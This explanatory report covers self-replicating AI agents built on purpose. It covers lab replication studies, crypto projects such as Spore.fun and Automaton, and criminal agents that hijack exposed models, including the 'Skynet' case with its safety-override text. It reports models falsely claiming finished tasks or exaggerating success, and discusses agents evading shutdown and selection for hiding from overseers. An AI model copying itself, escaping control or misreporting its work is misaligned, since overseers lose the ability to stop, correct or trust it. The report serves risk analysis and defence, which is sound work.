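# Self-replicating AI agents built on purpose by people, and what model refusals can do about them

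## What is a self-replicating AI agent, and what can a model's refusal prevent?

A self-replicating AI agent is software built around a language model that sets up working copies of itself on other computers, and each copy can do the same. Researchers have built such agents in the lab, and some people want one running outside it. Because of their training, many current models decline at least some requests to help. Users can still alter the model or choose another one, so how much protection this training gives is an open question.

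### What a copy consists of

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats the process. The model, harness and instructions together make an agent. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models. These are called open-weight models. With an API (application programming interface) model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Customers send text and get text back, but never hold the weights.

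*SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, uses a definition of a copy from earlier experiments. The copy must be separate, running, and functionally equivalent to the original, on a device the system can reach. A weight file sitting on a disk does not qualify because it isn't running. A replicator must also produce copies that can make further copies. An agent that installs a hundred working assistants is not a replicator if none of them can install another, because the copying ends after one generation.

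According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Palisade Research, a self-replicating agent must copy its instructions, harness and weights to a new machine. A replicator that carries all three is weight-based. Its main drawback is its size. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's experiments is about 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine needs specialised graphics processors with enough memory to run it. Once running, the copy does not depend on any AI company. It can continue as long as it has a machine and electricity and nobody notices it.

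An API-based replicator copies itself without copying the model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes this kind using OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became very popular that winter. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a handful of text files, around 50 kilobytes in all, which hold each agent's character, aims and notes. Everything else is free to download. The essay estimates that even with a long history attached, the text is at most a millionth the size of a large model's weights. In its harmless example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and overnight the agent rents one on her account, puts its files there and starts a second instance. Each instance then calls a model that some company hosts.

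The smaller agent depends on other companies. A hosting firm can close the server, the model provider can reject the calls, and a payment company can freeze the money. The essay's estimate of how hard a shutdown would be ranges from simple to very difficult. The hardest case is an agent that calls an open-weight model and runs on a decentralised network that no single firm operates.

Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that an agent can depend on an outside model and still count as a self-replicator, since no organism is fully independent and viruses borrow nearly all their machinery from a host. Because an API-based replicator does not copy its model, whoever runs the agent can switch to another model if one refuses to take part. The replacement must be good enough to keep a long-running agent going, and only the most advanced models were when the essay was published.

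An API model that cannot copy itself can still build a replicator from another model. Claude cannot copy its own weights because it has no access to them, so in the Palisade tests the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead. A model can therefore refuse to copy itself or refuse to help copy another model, and either kind of copying could give a person the replicator they want.

### Unwilling, unable or blocked

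Air and colleagues distinguish propensity, whether a system seeks to replicate, from capability, whether it would succeed if it tried. One can change without the other. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which measured a rise in replication capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations over the same period. Other groups have provoked attempts, but mostly by staging a situation that pushed the model towards one, such as having it learn that it would soon be replaced.

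When someone deliberately builds a self-replicating agent, they supply the motive, so a model with no inclination to copy itself may still do so on request. The only relevant propensity is the model's willingness to comply.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the AI Security Institute, divides the capability to self-replicate into obtaining the weights, getting a copy running on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persisting on those machines without falling back under human control. An API-based replicator skips the first step. The scores are now out of date, but the testers' observations of model behavior are still relevant. Some models reported a task as finished without having done anything. Others identified the environment as simulated and then refused, or left out subtasks that looked ethically dubious. A test that counts only successes would record all of this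 as inability. The difference matters to someone trying to build a replicator, because they may be able to talk or train a model out of unwillingness but would have to wait for a better model to overcome inability.

Safeguards outside the model are separate from refusals but easy to confuse with them. Hintze asked 34 language models to write a program that could serve as the ancestor of a self-replicating line, and lists only one refusal, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The provider's content filter blocked that request, so the refusal did not come from the model itself. The same model, working as Hintze's coding assistant, had already written every such program in the study.

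A filter of this kind inspects the traffic between customer and model. The provider controls both the filter and account bans, so a downloaded copy of the weights includes neither. Banks and cloud companies add barriers such as identity checks. In the RepliBench tests, no model passed a simulated identity check with forged documents, though the institute expected better image generators to change that. A trained refusal is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy does include it. The refusal lasts until the holder changes the weights to remove it or finds a wording that gets around it.

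### Why copying worries people

One practical fear is that a self-replicating agent would be hard to shut down. An operator can switch off a misbehaving agent on a single server, but once it has spread, someone must find and disable every copy, because any copy left running can replicate again.

The other fear comes from evolutionary theory. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* states the standard condition for natural selection, which is heritable variation in traits that affect reproductive success. This condition does not require cells or DNA. Suppose one version of an agent leaves two working copies per round, and an altered version, whose instructions happen to make it slightly better at avoiding notice, leaves three. If both start with a single copy and nothing stops them, the second outnumbers the first by about 58 to 1 after ten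 rounds. This can happen without anyone wanting an agent that hides. Selection favours any behaviour that helps an agent copy itself, which can include ignoring its owner, running scams for money or winning over people who will help.

Whether a replicator meets the condition depends on what it copies. Hintze points out that copies of a weight file are exact, so a lineage that only copies its weights has no variation and cannot evolve, though it could still spread. He also tried letting very small models mutate their own weights as they copied them. Those populations broke down, or adapted slightly and stalled, or switched off their mutation and stopped changing. This is only some reassurance about weight-based replicators, because they also carry instructions and stored notes, which can change from copy to copy while the weights stay fixed.

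Variation arises easily in API-based replicators. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, a mutation can be as small as a line the agent adds to its own files, which the next copy inherits. Prose also tolerates change better than program code does. In Hintze's simplest experiment, the inherited material was a 1,791-byte program that trained a tiny model to write out the same program again. Across three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and none of the altered ones worked, because nearly any slip in code breaks it. When he padded the program with comments that the computer ignores, a changed word in a comment survived and passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring. An agent's character file is more like the comments than the code, except that its words affect what the agent does. So the kind of replicator that is easiest to copy also seems to evolve most readily.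 According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, however, such agents can improve only within the limits of the underlying model's abilities, and the harm would probably be on the scale of computer viruses, well short of what an escaped advanced model might cause.

Biologists and philosophers have argued over how seriously to take this. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, where selection arises in the open without human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection among AIs need not produce selfish ones, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. People have bred dogs to be docile, and they can select AI systems for docility too. But in *The Selfish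 Machine*, he and Simon Friederich grant that AIs reproducing on their own without supervision could be a grave danger.

They still disagree about how close that is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite the Palisade results as a step that allows a move to the ecosystem setting, but concede that evolution did not produce them. The results are weak evidence that it is close, because the Palisade researchers supplied vulnerable target machines and ended their longest chain after three copies. The rest of the reply is mainly a precautionary argument that waiting for proof would be a mistake because the possible loss is so great.

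Boudry's reassurance depends on humans deciding, at least at first, which AI systems receive computing power and therefore which lines grow. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) states the same condition. Someone who deliberately builds a self-replicating agent makes that decision once and then gives up control over it.

### The hope and the objection

Training models to decline is appealing because selection needs a population to work on. If capable models would neither copy themselves nor help anyone build something that does, the first population would never form, and preventing it is far easier than suppressing it later. Hintze closes his paper by asking any AI model that reads it or trains on it not to make itself evolve.

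Such a request fits a danger in which the model starts the replication itself. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described a version of this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Air and colleagues credit that work with establishing agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. They discuss two threat models in their own paper: rogue agents that act on their own initiative, and agents that people release deliberately. They see fewer obstacles to deliberate release. A rogue advanced model would have to get its weights out of a guarded data centre and find hardware that could run them, while a person can download a smaller model and rent a machine for a few dollars an hour.

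Deliberate release puts that hope in doubt. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent systems, it is not clear how they would prevent others from building dangerous ones. The same objection applies to self-replicating agents.

1. Selection needs only one lasting line of replicators to get started.
2. A disposition against replication binds only the model that has it.
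3. Some people want a replicator to exist.
4. Those people can obtain a model that complies.

If all four hold, refusals cannot guarantee that selection never begins, however many models have them.

The first premise depends largely on the word "lasting". Selection can do little with a line that dies out within a week, and whether a line lasts depends on its reproduction number, the average number of working copies each copy makes before something stops it. Müller and colleagues appear to accept the premise. Through the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, they call for human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", which makes sense if a single leak is enough. But there is no agreed way to tell when the process has begun, and Rana and Singh (2026) ask for such a measure in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*.

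The second premise is close to true by definition, and a few examples are enough to support the third. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives one, a project called Automaton whose creator wants self-replicating agents in the wild.

The fourth is an empirical claim, and the early evidence is mixed. Air and colleagues note that further training can remove an open-weight model's safety training, and their Qwen models refused often but inconsistently. In Hintze's survey, five of nine leading models wrote a program that replicated and whose offspring replicated too. Two of seven mid-sized open-weight models did the same, but none of the eighteen smaller ones he ran on local machines did. These are toy programs that do little except reproduce inside a sealed environment, far simpler than an agent that finds its own servers. Still, the results suggest that a builder needs a fairly capable model and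 has more than one to choose from.

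## Who builds agents meant to pay for and copy themselves, and what became of them?

Some builders have found models that would comply, and have worked openly, publishing websites, manifestos and code. They and outside observers describe mostly financial problems since then, and rarely mention refusals.

ChaosGPT, the best-known early attempt, barely counts as an agent meant to pay for and copy itself. An anonymous user set it up in April 2023 with Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let OpenAI's models work through a task in a loop. Its goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. In public, it searched the web for weapons and posted on Twitter, which fell far short of renting a server and starting a copy of itself there.

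### Spore.fun, where coin buyers paid for the offspring

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing power, built Spore.fun, which opened on 25 December 2024. Phala presents it as a route to artificial general intelligence through evolution. Artificial life researchers were also interested in it, because their simulated worlds tend to produce new forms for a while and then stop. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) asked whether agents exposed to real markets and people would do better.

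Each agent began by launching a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token with no product behind it, whose price depends on how much attention it gets. The agent promoted the coin on X and was meant to pay for its computing with the proceeds. If the coin's total market value reached $500,000, the platform's code copied the agent's settings, randomly changed some of them, such as how often it posted, and started a child agent with its own wallet and coin. An agent whose coin didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, was supposed to shut itself down.

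Hu and Rong followed the project for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced payments on the blockchain and interviewed the developers. The original had two children, called Adam and Eve. The next generation had six members, the one after that four, and the last had one. The average number of children per agent rose from 2 to 3, then fell to about 0.7, 0.25 and finally zero. By 18 May 2025, all thirteen descendants had stopped running. The original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

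Some of the damage came from "snipers", traders and automated programs that buy new coins the moment they launch. They watched the wallets that paid for child launches and bought so much of each new coin that little was left for ordinary buyers. The developers responded with a patch that spread the money over seven trial launches and kept the least affected one, then wrote another patch when users complained about the first. The contest therefore depended on people rewriting its code, although its founding rule was that only AI may create AI. The developers also kept a kill switch, and X capped every account at 2,400 posts a day.

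The agents' money came from people buying coins. A coin's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins, not income, and most holders could never sell at that price. An earlier agent, Truth Terminal, drew on the same sort of attention. According to Hu and Rong, it solicited $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Novelty can fund one famous agent but is much less likely to fund later copies.

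Training the model to refuse could have done little here, because the language model wrote posts and replies, while ordinary code did the copying once the price crossed the threshold. Hu and Rong list five developments that the builders had not expected, and none of them is a model refusing to take part.

One of the five is relevant to evolution. Adam and Eve started with identical code, but after about two weeks of separate conversations online they answered differently when a developer proposed adding ideas from the community to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its line, while Eve welcomed the help. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' stored memories and the model's randomness, not to intention. Tong then made this unplanned difference heritable by writing it into separate rules for the two lines.

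### How Automaton works

Automaton leaves more of the work to the model. Its creator, Sigil Wen, announced it on 17 February 2026. According to CryptoRank's *Buterin slams Web4 superintelligent AI*, he claimed to have built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human." He gave his reasons in an interview two days later, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He argued that models are already clever enough but are held back because a person still has to log in, hand over credentials or approve each payment.

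According to the documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton*, which forks of the code include, the program creates an Ethereum wallet and obtains a key to Conway's services on its first run. A person supplies a name, the creator's address and a first set of instructions. The agent then runs in a loop in which the model receives its identity, balance and history, chooses an action and receives the result. It pays in stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, so no bank has to check who is paying.

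The agent's credit balance determines how it runs. With plenty of credit, it uses a leading model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops tasks that can wait. If credit falls further, it makes only minimal use of a model while it looks for income, and at zero it stops. A successful agent can create a child agent by starting a new virtual machine, putting money in a new wallet and writing the child's first instructions. The child then runs on its own and must cover its own costs.

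This is an API-based replicator. The agents run on Conway Cloud, for which Wen bought servers, and they reach Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi models through Conway's terminal. If Conway closed the service, even agents with money left would stop, unless someone had already set them up to run elsewhere.

### Three laws that anyone may delete

Every agent carries a written constitution of three laws, in order of priority. The first forbids harm, including fraud, malicious code and breaking into other systems, and ranks above the agent's own survival. The second requires the agent to support itself through honest work that others pay for voluntarily. The third forbids the agent to deceive anyone about what it is and gives its creator full audit rights, but also requires the agent to guard its reasoning and instructions against strangers.

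An agent can rewrite its own code while it runs, and the software logs each change. The agent cannot change the constitution, and every child receives the same text. These limits do not apply to a person who has the code. Conway Research released Automaton under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute a program as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text. The licence therefore allows someone to delete the three laws, or the check that protects them, though other legal duties may still apply. Deleting the laws also takes less skill than training a refusal out of a model, because they are in a text file.

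Even an unaltered constitution works only if the model follows it. The model receives the laws as text, along with notice that its balance is falling. Conway Research describes an agent in the last tier before shutdown as "seeking any path to revenue", which is hard to reconcile with a law that permits only honest work. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect this pressure on any agent that has to cover its own running costs. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper from the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, they write that an agent that starts out harmless may find that spam or phishing pays better and drift towards it. They think a model's safety training would make this drift less likely but could not rule it out.

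### What the first weeks produced

Most of the launch figures measure attention. Nancy (2026) reported more than 18,000 registered agents about a week after the announcement, which had drawn nearly 6 million views, in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment a dangerous game?*, an article for the crypto outlet PANews. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* lists 4,524 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub about three months after the project began. Registrations are better evidence of use, but they do not show how long an agent ran or whether it took in any money.

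Wen said in the interview that thousands of agents were running, and that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes. He had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up. This suggests that the agents were not covering their own costs, though TBPN Digest treats it as a sign of traction.

Wen was vague about which agents made money and how. He said that agents with a profitable method keep quiet about it, as human traders do. That may be true, but he gave no figure to support his central claim. Neither TBPN Digest nor Nancy identifies an agent that covered its costs over any stated period, or a child agent that earned back what its parent had given it. The only source of operating money that either traces is Wen himself. Automaton's tools also include a command for creators to top up an agent's balance.

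Speculators also put money into a token called CONWAY, rather than into the agents' work. According to Nancy, members of the crypto community launched the token, and its total market value briefly passed $11 million before falling a long way. Its promoters claimed that part of the trading fees went to Wen. If so, the project could bring in money without any agent doing anything useful.

### A child on a rented server, and two projects that aimed higher

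MEXC's *Cause for Concern* (2026), an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, appeared in the same weeks. It reports that an agent built on OpenClaw, the framework described earlier, rented a server, installed a child agent on it and bought the child access to a model. The agent paid in bitcoin, and supposedly no human approved the purchases or even knew about them.

The story came from Alby, a bitcoin wallet company with a commercial interest in it. Alby (2026) promoted it as the first case of its kind. But in a podcast listed on Fountain, Roland of Alby describes what appears to be the same agent as a personal assistant he had created, which could start further agents for jobs such as email and research. In Alby's guide, *Bitcoin payments in OpenClaw*, a person connects the wallet that the agent spends from. The agent may well have made the purchases without anyone approving each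 one, which would be new. But the evidence suggests that it used a person's wallet, and MEXC describes only one child agent on one server, with no grandchildren to show that the original agent was a replicator.

That child also depended on a hosting company. A project called Moltbunker promised to remove this dependence with a decentralised network on which agents could run and copy themselves. *Personality Self-Replicators* says the project is probably a crypto scam that will never work, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year or so.

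Moloch Research has a similar aim. *Ode to Tunnel Vision*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length from the group's white paper on an agent called NAVIR. According to the post, the group launched NAVIR in November 2024 as performance art, an AI whose only purpose was to hoard computing power. The builders later decided to make it so autonomous that nobody could stop it, and in June 2025 they began testing it on Akash, a decentralised hosting market. They claim it can manage its servers and earn revenue, though the quoted passages give no sums. They also concede that no AI system has yet achieved full autonomy.

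### What an agent would have to earn

Qu and colleagues set out what these projects would need to work, sorting agents into four levels. At the first level, a human sponsor pays for everything. At the second, the agent earns at least as much as it spends, but whoever runs its server can still stop it. At the third, it makes copies of itself faster than others can remove them, and at the fourth, it also changes its methods when conditions change. They judge existing projects of this kind, including Spore.fun, to be fragile because most rely on a single source of income, usually a meme coin.

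To reach the second level, an agent must meet this condition over a period such as a week:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + server + transaction fees + failed attempts

Suppose an agent starts with $60 and does small writing jobs online. It attempts ten a week and spends $7 per job on inference (running the model), including retries. Its server costs $5 a week, and tools and fees another $5, so it spends $80 a week however many jobs clients accept. Clients pay $20 for each job they accept. These figures are invented to illustrate how narrow the margin can be.

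| Jobs paid for, out of ten | Weekly income | Weekly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 | $80 | Gains $20 a week |
| 4 | $80 | $80 | Survives, but can never afford a child |
| 3 | $60 | $80 | Runs out of money after three weeks |

Now let a child cost $80, made up of $60 in seed money and $20 to set it up. An agent that gains $20 a week can pay for one every four weeks without touching its own reserve. Whether the line grows depends on how long each agent lasts. If *s* is the weekly surplus, *L* the average lifetime in weeks and *K* the price of a child, the reproduction number is roughly

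R = s × L / K

The line grows only if R is above 1, so in this example the average agent has to last more than four weeks. If hosting companies close the average agent after three weeks, R is 0.75 and the line dies out, even though every agent in it makes a profit while it runs. If the average agent lasts eight weeks, R is 2. If a quarter of the children never start properly, the threshold rises to a little over five weeks.

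Qu and colleagues' third level requires new copies to appear faster than others take down existing ones. In the example, each agent produces an average of 0.25 copies per week, so the number of agents falls once takedowns remove more than a quarter of them each week.

Most of the cost is inference. If its price halved and nothing else changed, the weekly surplus would rise from $20 to $55, and the agent could pay for a new copy about every ten days. This is a reason to expect self-funding to get easier as models get cheaper. But the copies all sell the same service, so they compete with each other, and with human freelancers and other people's agents, who can use the cheaper models too. In the example, losing one job a week would stop all growth.

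Real figures are scarce. Qu and colleagues cite one builder's LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for agents on the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.5. Running an agent around the clock at that price would cost $168 a week, leaving $32 of the $200 for the server and everything else. The two figures come from different systems, and one good week is weak evidence, but together they suggest that an agent could conceivably break even.

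Qu and colleagues read benchmark results as evidence that agents can earn more than they cost on a range of paid tasks. But they note that most benchmarks set one isolated task at a time, while a self-funding agent has to find the work, get past checks meant to keep bots out, and cope with price changes. Strangers will also try to trick it into sending them its money. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many attempts at self-funding fail and some succeed, but adds that hype is hard to tell from fact because one of the products on sale is a guide to making money with OpenClaw.

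Qu and colleagues nevertheless call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, because every part they need already exists somewhere: wallets, rentable servers, paid work, and software that updates itself. They do not show an agent that has combined these parts and kept running.

A builder can also pay for the copies instead of waiting for agents to earn the money. At $80 each, $1,000 would fund twelve copies of the agent in the example. The population would last only until the builder's money ran out, unless some of the agents learned to earn their own before then.

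Qu and colleagues expect profit-seeking builders to share a wallet with the copies or take a cut of their earnings. A shared wallet also gives the builder some control, because withdrawing the money can halt the copies. Automaton gives each copy a separate wallet, which leaves the builder with neither income nor control. Qu and colleagues expect this arrangement mainly from people who release agents as open-ended experiments.

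### The critics and the builders' answers

Automaton's most prominent critic was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who replied to Wen's announcement on 19 February. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, meaning that people would see and correct less of what AI systems do. He wrote that for now this produces slop that solves nobody's problems, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humans. Nancy reports that he also said agents running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic are hardly sovereign.

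COAI Research's *Position*, a paper on Automaton, warns of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over economic roles. *Ode to Tunnel Vision* accuses the builders of treating the off switch as a defect to remove. It also accuses AI safety researchers of ignoring the builders because they work in crypto. The post concedes that most of these agents are still easy to stop, since many run on ordinary cloud services and fall for simple tricks.

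Some defenders answer that objecting is useless. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, told critics that models will improve without anyone's permission, so it makes sense to build and shape the platforms that such agents run on. Nader Dabit, formerly of Eigen Labs, wants more experiments of this kind and would let the bad ideas die naturally. That is a fair answer to the charge that Automaton is useless, but it does not address Buterin's other worry, that an experiment will succeed and nobody will be able to stop it. Moloch Research does not try to address that worry. When asked how it would keep NAVIR from evolving in dangerous directions, the group replied that it was there to break the rules, not to define them.

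Wen argues that it is safer to build such agents in public, where people can watch how they develop, than to let others build them in private. The argument has some merit, since critics could examine the three laws and the survival tiers only because he had published them. But publication also gave the code to people who might want to remove the laws. Wen did not publish the agents' earnings, so nobody outside the project can check whether they cover their own costs.

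## Have criminals or states built self-spreading AI agents?

Sigil Wen had to pay for Automaton's computing power, partly with his own credit cards. In 2026, several criminal groups stole theirs, and some of their agents chose their own next steps during real break-ins. But by December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed an AI agent outside a laboratory that copies itself and keeps running without its operator.

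Four tests help to show how close a case comes:

1. Does it spread to new machines?
2. Does it carry its own model, or obtain one?
3. Does it choose its own actions?
4. Do its copies continue without the operator?

A self-sustaining AI replicator has to pass all four tests. An ordinary computer worm can pass the first and last without AI, because fixed code does the copying.

### The agent called "Skynet"

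The closest case comes from the security company Symantec, which published its findings on 21 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy made to look like an AI service left unprotected on the internet. That summer, the operators of an attack agent mistook it for a working model and sent it their full instructions, with definitions of about 74 tools.

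The agent combines a harness, which contains the tools for scanning, breaking in and stealing data, with someone else's language model, which does the planning. The operators reach the model through an unprotected server or with a stolen API key, the code a provider uses to identify which customer to bill. In what the operators called "Skynet" mode, the model was to keep finding and attacking targets for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. It was to steal databases and login details, and install software that uses the victim's machine to mine cryptocurrency. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* adds that the agent was supposed to reinfect systems it had already compromised.

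The agent therefore has two sets of victims, as Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* explains. One pays for the model's planning, and the other loses data and processing power. The agent's tools also search for more leaked keys and open AI services, so one break-in could give it access to a model for the next. Symantec called this "a design meant to sustain itself", as quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

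All of this is evidence of what the operators wanted. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not execute the attacker's tools, so it could not show whether the agent can break into anything. Arab 48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) notes that 100,000 steps is a limit the operators wrote into the design, and that nobody observed the agent taking that many. A day after the instructions arrived, a request from another address delivered a disguised script for installing mining software, apparently written for camera servers, which the decoy also did not run.

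The decoy also logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were scans for AI services, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for configuration files, so the total does not measure how far "Skynet" had spread. According to TechRadar, Symantec did not say how many attackers were involved or how many victims they had compromised, although TechRadar's summary says the agent installed miners and stole credentials. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, citing The Register, reports that the researchers had no evidence that the tool had been used in real large-scale attacks, though it appeared ready to use.

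It is also doubtful that the agent copies itself. Punto Informatico describes the result as a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, made up of agents under a chief agent. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, a hijacked model only supplies the planning, while the tool's own modules do the scanning, breaking in and mining. The agent leaves a miner on a victim's machine. An API-based replicator would also have to install its harness and instructions there, and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor Help Net Security lists a function that does that. The design would give the operators more models and more infected machines, but apparently not more agents. Adding them may be easy, since a group that can install a miner on a machine can install other software there.

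The operators seem to have expected refusals. Their instructions included several layers of text meant to override the safety training of commercial models. It is unknown whether this text works, because the decoy had no model behind it. A refusal would protect the targets of that request, but the agent was designed to look for other models. The failed attempt would also cost its operators almost nothing, because someone else pays for the computing.

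### Stolen models as a resource

Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking, and others had found attackers building agents on it before Symantec did. On 12 June 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an attacker using other people's exposed models to direct an automated hacking tool. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) describes three more operators, whom the security firm Zenity Labs caught taking over exposed model servers between March and May. One sent 140,000 characters of instructions that set up an automated attack on a French auction site and told the model not to ask for permission. Symantec says that the techniques in "Skynet" are not new, but that their combination in one self-directed agent stands out.

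Attackers have many servers to choose from. According to Infobae, SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting open-weight models. About half could carry out actions as well as write text. It is unclear how many could plan a long attack, since that takes a capable model and many of the servers may run small ones.

Some attackers check which model they have found. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that a decoy run by the security firm GreyNoise logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, attackers used two IP addresses to contact AI services tens of thousands of times. To identify the model without setting off alarms, they asked simple questions, such as how many states the US has.

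Other thieves sell the access they steal. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoys over 40 days and described an organised operation that made money from exposed AI systems. Its market resold access to more than 30 model providers at well below the usual price, according to Infobae. Someone who wants a capable model for an agent can therefore buy stolen access without knowing how to steal it.

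Theft makes it much easier for an agent to cover its costs. The agent in the earlier example, which does writing jobs, spent $70 of its $80 weekly costs on running the model. With stolen access, a single $20 job would more than cover the remaining $10.

Stolen access doesn't last, however. The owner may notice the bill, cancel the key or close the server. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one group that used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. An agent that kept each key that long would need about 17 keys a year. That seems achievable given how many services are exposed, but the three-week figure comes from a single case in which people ran the operation.

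### Malware that consults a model

Some malware is mostly ordinary code that calls a language model for one task. Google's threat intelligence group described an example called Promptflux in November 2025. Promptflux prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that security software would not recognise it, and it used conventional methods to try to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Google judged that the program was still in development and could not break into a victim's network.

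Google also reported that the Russian state hacking group APT28 had used a program called Promptsteal in a real operation against Ukraine. The program used a hosted Qwen model to generate commands for collecting information to steal from the infected computer, but the model did not help it spread.

In a third case, the security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found PromptLock, ransomware that used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write its attack scripts. Researchers at New York University then identified it as their own laboratory prototype. This mistake is a reason to be cautious about assuming that captured AI malware is criminal when its makers are unknown. That includes "Skynet", although somebody did send Skynet's instructions to what looked like a stranger's server.

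### Agents that work for an operator

The strongest evidence of agents choosing their own actions comes from attacks that did not involve self-copying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack around thirty organisations. According to AI Magazine (2026), AI carried out 80% to 90% of the attack independently. Anthropic later wrote that the campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated the techniques, and that less dangerous attackers had used about as many techniques.

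Anthropic could see and disrupt the campaign because it depended on a model that Anthropic hosted. AI Magazine also reports that Claude sometimes made up data and credentials or exaggerated its success. An operator can catch such errors by checking the results, but nobody checks the work of an agent replicating alone. If that agent mistakes a failed copy for a working one, it may leave no working copy behind.

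By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting more automation. Its misuse report describes a Russian espionage group whose targets included Ukrainian and other European governments. The group's agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When a product did, the agents altered the malware and retested it until nothing detected it. A person stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for this process.

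This loop has some features of evolution, since it produces variants and keeps those that escape detection. But it is what Müller and colleagues call a breeder setting, because people set the goal. The agents were breeding malware for stealth, and nothing in the case suggests that they were reproducing themselves.

The same report describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. After breaking into a software company, one affiliate extracted login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work, but people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, according to Anthropic.

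Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse. It also directly observes only what happens on its own service, so it would not see a criminal running an open-weight model on private hardware unless that person also used Claude.

Other companies have seen agents recover from problems during an attack. Slashdot, quoting The Register's account of Sysdig's research, describes an operation called JadePuffer in which an agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. The agent also collected API keys for language models. It would need such keys to keep running at someone else's expense, but it would also have to switch to one and continue on its own.

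Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker, "knaithe", who combined an open-source agent with a DeepSeek model. The system surveyed targets and looked for weaknesses, but the fully autonomous part of the attack stalled at login barriers, and the attacker took over by hand. A self-replicating agent that stalled at the same point would need a person to get it past the login, or another copy that had found an easier target.

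### How the cases compare

| Case | Does it spread? | Does it carry or obtain a model? | Does it choose its own actions? | Do copies continue without the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Skynet" | Designed to infect machines, apparently with miners rather than copies of the agent | Designed to take over other people's models | Yes, by design | No evidence of copies |
| Promptflux | Tried to, with ordinary code | No, it called Gemini | No, the model only rewrote code | Not shown |
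| Chinese espionage campaign | No sign of it | No, the operators used Claude | Mostly, once people had set the targets | No sign of copies |
| Russian malware loop | No sign of the agents spreading | No, the operators used Claude | Partly, within a set process | No sign of copies |
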